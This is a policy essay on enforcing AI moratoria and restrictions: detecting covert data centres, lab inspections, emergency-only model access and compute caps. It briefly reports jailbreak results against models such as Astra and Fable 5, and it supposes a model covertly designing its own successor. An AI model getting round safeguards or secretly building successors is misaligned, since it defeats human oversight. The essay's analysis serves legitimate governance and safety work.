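A secret data center on the seabed would be hard to build and maintain. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider one with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large training runs break down often, and repairs would be difficult underwater. Meta's engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. The builders would also need submarine-grade hulls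 and perhaps one of the 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the right power cables. Teague and colleagues think a rich state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

### How small a project inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks. Authorities must stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that the first two tasks remain manageable even if the rules cover small clusters. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments can shut the handful of factories that make advanced chips.

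They expect enforcement to fail first at finding undeclared chips. For each method of finding them, they look for a "breaking point", the facility size below which the method stops working. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents because it has cooling towers on an unusually small building. At about 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at about 100 the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

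The table below combines their descriptions with the time each facility would need to reach two limits. The lower limit is MIRI's 10²⁴ operations, and the higher is 10²⁷, where two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban. The times again assume that each chip runs continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, although the rate in real training runs is often less than half that.

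| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |

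So a container could exceed MIRI's limit in four months, and satellites would not help find it. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it lets everyone legally get much closer to a dangerous model.

The figure of 10,000 is less certain than it looks. It comes from a single public analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

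Sales records give an upper limit on the number of AI chips that could be used in secret. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for many hidden clusters, which their owners might link together. A MIRI staff member concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft treaty does too little about training spread over many sites.

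### Breakout time and the odds of discovery

Hiding some chips helps a violator only if they can finish their project before anyone stops it. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules allow to a dangerous capability. A moratorium works if inspectors can find the project and governments can stop it within the breakout time.

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. The chance that it stays hidden for 12 months is 0.9¹², or about 28%, and for 24 months it is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Doubling the breakout time from 12 to 24 months therefore cuts the violator's chance of staying hidden by more than two-thirds, even if inspections don't improve. Inspectors would need 22 months to have a 90% chance of finding the project, and governments would need more time to respond.

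This arithmetic assumes independence, meaning that a project's chance of escaping notice next month doesn't depend on how long it has already escaped. In practice, whatever hid a project from inspectors in March will probably hide it in April. If half of all secret projects are careless, with a 19% monthly chance of discovery, and half are expert, with a 1% chance, the average in the first month is still 10%. But about 48% of the projects remain hidden after one year and 40% after two. By then nearly all the hidden projects are expert ones, and extra time does much less to expose them. The arithmetic can also understate the chance of discovery if a project becomes more conspicuous as it hires people and buys chips.

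The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on a very long breakout time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the forecasters think the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They think a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. Even if its chance of discovery were just 1% a month, such a project would have only about a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years.

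It is much less certain that this would take a decade. The plan's supplement, as quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. That many chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days, so most of the decade would have to be spent on research rather than on any single training run.

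The AI Futures Project wants to restrict algorithmic progress because ideas, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. One commenter asked what would prevent the project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Scher's evidence supports this concern, because a project with over a million chips could run an enormous number of eight-chip experiments. Efficiency gains elsewhere would also shorten the decade.

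### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Whole-Lab Inspection, a plan from AI Frontiers, would let American and Chinese inspectors see roughly what a company's head of security sees, including code, experiment logs and records of chip use, but not change anything. Much of this material already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could search it for suspicious activity and pass the results to a person.

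Suppose an inspector at Hygeia's developer notices that a job labelled "drug discovery" is using a tenth of the company's chips. She can read the code and question the engineers, and if Hygeia turns out to be designing its own successor, she can report it the same day. She could not learn this from satellite images or power readings. Inspectors could also enforce more specific rules than a ban on large training runs, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work alone.

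One worry is that the deal would expose company secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal most of them anyway, and that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, while an AI company's work logs are close to a set of instructions for building its systems. If the deal collapsed, the country that had been behind would know much more than it did at the start, and its breakout time would be shorter.

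War on the Rocks argues that problems of this kind make each other worse. Stronger inspection exposes more secrets, while limits on inspection leave doubts that domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand stronger inspection. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence don't resolve this, because they make it easier both to detect cheating and to extract secrets. Whole-Lab Inspection is still probably the best available check on known companies.

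### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work it had promised to end. The convention provided for no inspections. Much of the programme operated through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the programme employed a commonly estimated 30,000 to 60,000 people at dozens of sites, and some of them prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

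In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980, but some eminent Western scientists found the official story plausible. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what he had worked on. British and American teams visited several sites in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

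The convention took effect in March 1975, about 175 months before Pasechnik defected. If the monthly chance of such a disclosure had been 10%, the programme would have had about one chance in 100 million of staying secret that long. At about 0.4% a month, it would have had an even chance. Tens of thousands of people knew at least part of the secret, so this low rate is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would quickly expose a small AI project.

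An AI treaty would have some advantages over the ban on biological weapons, since it could provide for inspections from the start and AI depends on a chip supply chain, which has no equivalent for germs. The Soviet case also suggests that inspections can reassure people as well as catch violators. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had assumed that the Americans were running a secret programme, but he changed his mind after touring their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

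### Secret work with permission

A government that halts private AI development may exempt its own. American intelligence agencies already seem to be acquiring their own computing capacity. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret funding package for agencies such as the NSA and CIA, but the description is an AI-generated summary and its details may be wrong. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* presents three scenarios for how Beijing might handle a model that matches Mythos, Anthropic's powerful 2026 system. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the public hears only rumours.

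The case for an exemption is that a government can guard a dangerous model better than a company can, and could use powerful AI systems to study safety during the halt. But guarding the model may be harder than this argument assumes. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chain could have Chinese sabotage devices in its data centres, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. Perrigo describes a similar weakness across the industry in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

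Secrecy can therefore keep information from a country's own officials without keeping it from rivals. Harry Truman learnt the full details of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, only after he became president in April 1945, when Stalin's spies had already been reporting on it for years. An exempt AI programme could likewise escape oversight by its own legislature and courts while a rival followed it closely.

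Shadow development would also undermine a treaty, because foreign observers could not tell an exempt programme from a violation. Each side would have to open its most secret laboratory to the other's inspectors or accept that the other might be breaking the treaty. With inspections, foreign officials would know more about the work than the taxpayers funding it.

### One project for the whole world

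In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a way to avoid rival state programmes. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, fund the consortium together and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a version of Hygeia that only read scans. The proposal leaves open how governments would agree to the ban or enforce it.

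The safety argument is strong. With no competitor about to overtake it, the consortium could spend two years testing a model. Its researchers could practise controlling powerful systems, which a full moratorium would forbid. One set of buildings is also easier to guard than twenty, and the consortium's lead would give governments some protection if a covert project appeared.

That protection depends on the consortium keeping its secrets. If someone stole its model weights, a covert project could skip years of work, so the consortium might shorten the breakout time of the violators it was meant to guard against. The members would still need inspectors to look for violators.

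The larger problem is that whoever directed the consortium would have the strongest AI in the world and no competitor to check its claims about safety or its use of the model. Spreading votes among governments would help, but the staff who ran the machines could matter more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions data centres that rival states would build and physically secure together, which would make it harder for one member to seize the hardware. Openness about methods would be another check. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn which research was frightening and stop doing it. But the more the consortium published, the more it would help covert projects, so outside scientists might have to examine the work under secrecy rules of their own.

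A country that is behind might also refuse to join. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. China could object in the same way to a consortium that began with American models and mostly American staff.

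### Models that stay inside the company

Shadow development is legal if a halt covers only the release of new models, or only training runs above a certain size. The developer of Hygeia could keep the model on its own servers, use it to design drugs, and sell the drugs. Patients would get some of the benefit, and strangers could not ask the model for a pathogen recipe. But the company could also use thousands of copies of Hygeia to develop a better version, and the public would know only that the company had released nothing new.

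Because a company can keep developing models without releasing them, the lack of a product launch is poor evidence of a pause. A rival government would have to assume that the unreleased model was stronger than the last public one, without knowing by how much, and might speed up its own work in response. The company's staff would face the dangers of an autonomous system before anyone outside had tested it.

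Whole-Lab Inspection would address this more directly than counting training operations would. Inspectors could track how much computing power the company used to run Hygeia internally, and require a person to approve any training run the model proposed. MIRI's draft treaty is blunter and prohibits more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model.

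## Emergency-only use

When a developer already has a powerful model on its servers, a government can restrict access to the model instead of destroying it. Emergency-only use can reserve the model for declared emergencies or for named defenders, such as the teams that protect power grids from hackers. Under the second option, a few public health laboratories could use Hygeia every day instead of waiting for an epidemic. Either way, the restriction has to cover the developer's own staff as well as its customers.

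Neither the United States nor the European Union has an emergency-only rule for frontier models. American medicines law and one article of the EU's AI Act show how one might work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their own models in a similar way.

### How the United States authorises medicines in an emergency

Any emergency rule has to specify who declares the emergency, what evidence they need, who gets access, when access ends and who reviews the decision. The United States has had such a rule for medicines since 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only on substantial evidence that it works. An emergency use authorisation lets doctors use an unapproved product sooner.

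*Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the FDA's guidance to industry, describes two decisions that must come before the FDA can authorise emergency use. First, the secretary of health, defence or homeland security determines that there is an emergency or a serious risk of one. The health secretary then declares that the situation justifies emergency use. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization For Medical Products For Use In Emergencies*, the FDA can authorise a product only while that declaration is in effect.

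The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening condition. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) point out that "may be effective" is a lower standard of evidence than ordinary approval requires.

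On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for some hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, at the request of the federal agency that had asked for it (FDA, 2020). By then a large British trial had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and the FDA had reports of serious heart problems. According to the revocation letter, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, it was no longer reasonable to believe that the drugs might work or that their benefits outweighed their risks.

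Such a low standard makes reversals likely, and a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. Suppose officials think a drug has a 30% chance of saving ten lives per 1,000 patients, and know that its side effects will kill two. They expect to save three people and lose two, so they authorise it. If a trial then lowers their estimate from 30% to 5%, they expect to save an average of half a life and still lose two, so they should withdraw the authorisation.

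A mistaken emergency authorisation would be harder to correct for an AI model than for a drug. The evidence against hydroxychloroquine came from a trial outside the emergency programme, whereas a locked model would have few users anywhere to learn from. Doctors could stop giving patients the tablets, but people who had used a model to find weaknesses in software would still know about them after the government locked it again.

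Congress treats emergency authorisation as a stopgap, and the U.S. Code requires the health secretary to regularly review each product's progress towards ordinary approval. An AI model under emergency-only use would have no similar route to general use unless lawmakers created one.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Developers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must show that the systems meet the AI Act's requirements before putting them on the market, a process called conformity assessment. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a specific system into use before that process ends. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue in the meantime.

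After a flood, for example, a city might want software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. If there is an imminent threat to life, police or civil protection teams may start using a system without permission and request it during or soon after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This rule works for outputs such as a list of suspects, but not for knowledge about a pathogen, which officials cannot unlearn.

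Article 46 shortens the wait but lowers the standard less than American medicines law does, because the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also notify the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. American law leaves emergency authorisations to the agencies' discretion, so courts have little room to intervene.

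General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment, so lawmakers could not use Article 46 to allow their emergency use. They could still copy its procedure, and the 15-day review by other governments would be worth keeping.

### Models reserved for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received the model for defensive work, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix flaws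 before attackers had a comparable tool.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people.

A week later, the company released Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, but has much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, and in October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. The public waited only about nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, although its strongest cyber capabilities remained restricted.

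OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but at first limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and later give defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

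A partial lock takes much less away from the public than a full one. Doctors could use Hygeia to read scans while only approved laboratories could ask it about pathogens. But the public version has to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested it with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters behind them. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work.

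The companies chose these limits on Mythos Preview and Astra, and no law required them. No official declared an emergency, and the companies decided who counted as a defender. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government did ask OpenAI to limit another model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### The order that took Fable 5 away

The US government did the opposite when it used emergency-style powers to make Anthropic withdraw models that people were already using. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off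 everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. The department does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation, according to Lawfare. It had often sent such letters about chip exports to China.

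Applying these powers to a chatbot was new. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and never received the weights, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The military-intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality. Lawfare called the legal framework at least facially plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

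The order had few of the safeguards in the medicines law. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick gave no reasons for it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked him on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change that list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

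The evidence behind the order seems thin. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The administration held that the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

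The order led to a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more programming requests that are harmless. The defenders, however, had gone two weeks without Mythos 5. An emergency law could avoid some of these problems by requiring officials to show, before they withdraw a model, that its dangerous capability isn't already available elsewhere.

### Emergencies that never end

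The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, but governments often keep emergency powers for much longer. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The health secretary's declarations supporting emergency authorisations for medicines also expired after a year unless renewed, until Congress removed that limit in 2013. The COVID-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the declarations supporting its emergency authorisations continued.

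Cyberattacks happen every day, so a minister could honestly declare a cyber emergency at almost any time and never withdraw it. An agency with access to a locked model would have a strong reason to encourage such a declaration. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments define the triggers for emergency powers in advance and subject their use to scrutiny and judicial limits. A trigger such as "hospitals in three regions have lost their computer systems" would be harder to interpret broadly than "a serious threat to national security".

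A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date, helps only if the people who benefit from the power cannot renew it themselves. The Iran emergency has continued past more than 40 annual deadlines because the president can renew it with a signature. If access to a locked model ended after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it, the emergency would end by default. Legislators might still vote for extensions out of fear, but they would have to do so publicly.

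The restriction also needs an end date. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, keeping the original from the public mostly hurts defenders.

### Who counts as a defender

Named defenders gain an advantage over everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so their competitors had good reason to worry. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees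 defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial interest in whom it approves.

If officials chose the defenders instead, political favouritism could replace commercial favouritism. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help in either case. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like this.

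Even a fair process must settle how many organisations get access. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 2% with 200 organisations, but it is practically certain with 200,000. A government can protect an unrestricted model well if only a small group uses it, but would struggle to do so if it gave that version to most of the people who need the model. Tiers of access are a reasonable compromise, since a small hospital needs help fixing its own software far more than it needs a tool for attacking hardened systems.

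### Practice, and the risk of theft

People are bad at using tools they rarely touch. The National Security Agency employs many of the government's best hackers, yet Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help. A hospital that received Hygeia on the first day of an epidemic would have much less expertise to draw on.

Waiting for a declared emergency would lose most of the benefit of AI for cyber defence. Anthropic's partners can now use a model to find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. If maintainers could fix 500 a week, the first 10,000 would take 20 weeks, so defenders need the model long before an attack. Waiting makes more sense in an epidemic, because researchers cannot design a drug for a new pathogen until they know what it is.

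Drills would reduce the training problem. Twice a year, the health authority could unlock Hygeia for a day, give doctors the early data from a past epidemic and compare their decisions with what later proved right. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises and rapid-response teams for AI crises in general. The FDA accepts data on some products before an emergency begins, and an AI authority could likewise test a locked model in advance. Each drill would briefly expose the model, but it would also test whether the lock, the staff and the chain of command worked.

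A locked model is still a file that someone can steal. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, writes in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the test conditions aren't clear from the remark alone. But if the remark is even roughly right, putting a model on a classified network would not protect it from an attacker with a similar model.

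Theft of the model would do more harm under emergency-only use than under general release, because the thief could use it every day while most defenders waited for permission. Keeping the weights offline and requiring several officials to unlock them together would make theft harder. These safeguards would also slow a legitimate release, so drills should measure how long the unlocking takes.

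## Compute caps combined with red-teaming

A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may hold or use for training. It acts earlier than emergency-only use, which tries to contain a powerful model after a company has trained it. Models below the cap remain legal, and some could still be dangerous, so this regime also requires red-teaming before release.

### Counting the operations in a training run

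The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating training compute in its guidelines on the AI Act. It applies to dense language models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (mostly the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

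Suppose Hygeia has 200 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer can check this estimate against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, Hygeia's training would take about 17 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both estimates, because a large gap between them would give a regulator a reason to investigate.

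The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in estimates of training compute. Hygeia's true figure could therefore be anywhere from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, which could put it above or below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. That uncertainty is tolerable if crossing the threshold means more paperwork, but a cap would make the training run illegal, so it would need a stricter method of measurement or a safety margin.

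Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count the computing used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and for generating private training data, including samples they throw away. They can leave out exploratory research, evaluations and red-teaming. Leaving out red-teaming is sensible because counting it would give a company close to the threshold a reason to test less.

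### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties for developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

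A lower figure of 10²³ helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that companies that modify someone else's model can also take on duties, generally when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, an example given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the law's text, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature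 conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

European governments have mostly argued about whether to raise their threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ with a review twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). It was still 10²⁵ after lawmakers amended the Act in July.

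Raising the threshold makes sense for a law that directs a small staff towards the leading models. But a cap is intended to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, so it has to fall as methods improve. If a government turned the EU's threshold into a cap and then raised it to 10²⁶ to reduce paperwork, it would legalise the models the cap was meant to prevent.

### Limits on each training run

The simplest cap applies to a single model. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total computing that goes into any model's output. Developers would have to report models at or above 10²⁵ operations. Counting the total would prevent a company from stopping just below the limit and continuing the training later as a separate project.

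The level of a compute cap matters more than its wording. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs in January 2026 at close to 10²⁷ operations, so Aguirre's limit would mainly have restricted the next generation of models. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ is a thousand times lower and would rule out many models that people already use. The Sanders–Casar pause is in between, at 10²⁵. Nobody has good evidence about how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so these proposals partly reflect different guesses.

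### Limits on each developer

A company could obey a limit on each training run and still train 20 models just below it, using each one to learn how to improve the next. A government could prevent this by limiting the chips a developer holds or the operations it performs in a year. Export controls already limit some countries' access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests allowing only those who accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

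A government could also let companies trade allowances. Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade system, the government would give each large AI company free annual allowances for running models. Efficient companies could sell spare allowances, and companies that exceeded theirs would face heavy penalties.

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company weighs better performance against a running cost of *a* per operation. Its best choice is (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how performance improves with computing. If an allowance costs *b* per operation, *a* + *b* replaces *a* in this formula. When *k* is 1, an allowance priced at three times the running cost halves the company's computing.

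The system is designed to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, and it doesn't restrict training. Each company's free allowances grow with its output, so the total could keep rising unless the government tightened the efficiency standard. A version designed for safety would need a fixed total that covered training. Even then, trading could concentrate the allowances in whichever company would pay most to build the strongest model.

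### Limits on the share of computing used for training

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring American AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for developing more capable models. Companies could keep most of their revenue, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a moratorium.

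Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, so the proposal relies on companies publishing their safety research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would be funding research that its competitors could also use. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Auditors with broad access inside each company would check the allocations. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, because either could turn serving customers into a source of training data.

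A limit set as a share of a company's compute rises as the company adds chips. Suppose a company has a million chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The remaining 5% of its compute could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, though the company would then have nothing left for experiments. If it doubled its chips, the same run would take about one month.

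The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, although the time would be more valuable later. An alternative rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most if AI began improving itself quickly. But auditors would have to judge whether an AI system was helping with research, which is harder than measuring how many chips serve customers.

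### Limits on new data centres

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, about six months before his and Casar's bill on superintelligence. The act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It defines these as sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling, whatever their stated purpose. Twenty megawatts is enough to power about 15,000 H100s.

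Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI and sharing the industry's wealth. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and affected communities would need the power to reject them. The new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. These conditions are so broad that the halt could last many years, even if AI safety improved.

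Under the bill, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Buildings are easy to check. The bill counts companies under common control as one owner, and any limit on developers would need the same rule. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

However, existing data centres could keep training models of any size. A company with a million chips could move half of them from serving customers to training a model, while a new competitor could not build a data centre for its own chips. The bill would slow the growth of computing power in the United States but could entrench the companies that already have most of it.

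Local moratoria are weaker as AI policy. The more than 30 measures that voters passed in November 2026 restrict construction in particular places, and a developer can often go to the next county or state. They would limit the national supply only if enough places with cheap land and electricity adopted them. A council can still have good local reasons to refuse a data centre, such as noise or pressure on the water supply.

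### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

If algorithmic efficiency rises *r*-fold a year, then 10²⁵ operations will do the work of today's 10²⁶ after log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, found a gain of about threefold a year. Later work by Epoch AI researchers, which combined many benchmarks into a single scale, found about sixfold. Scher estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), but described the analysis as quick and possibly mistaken.

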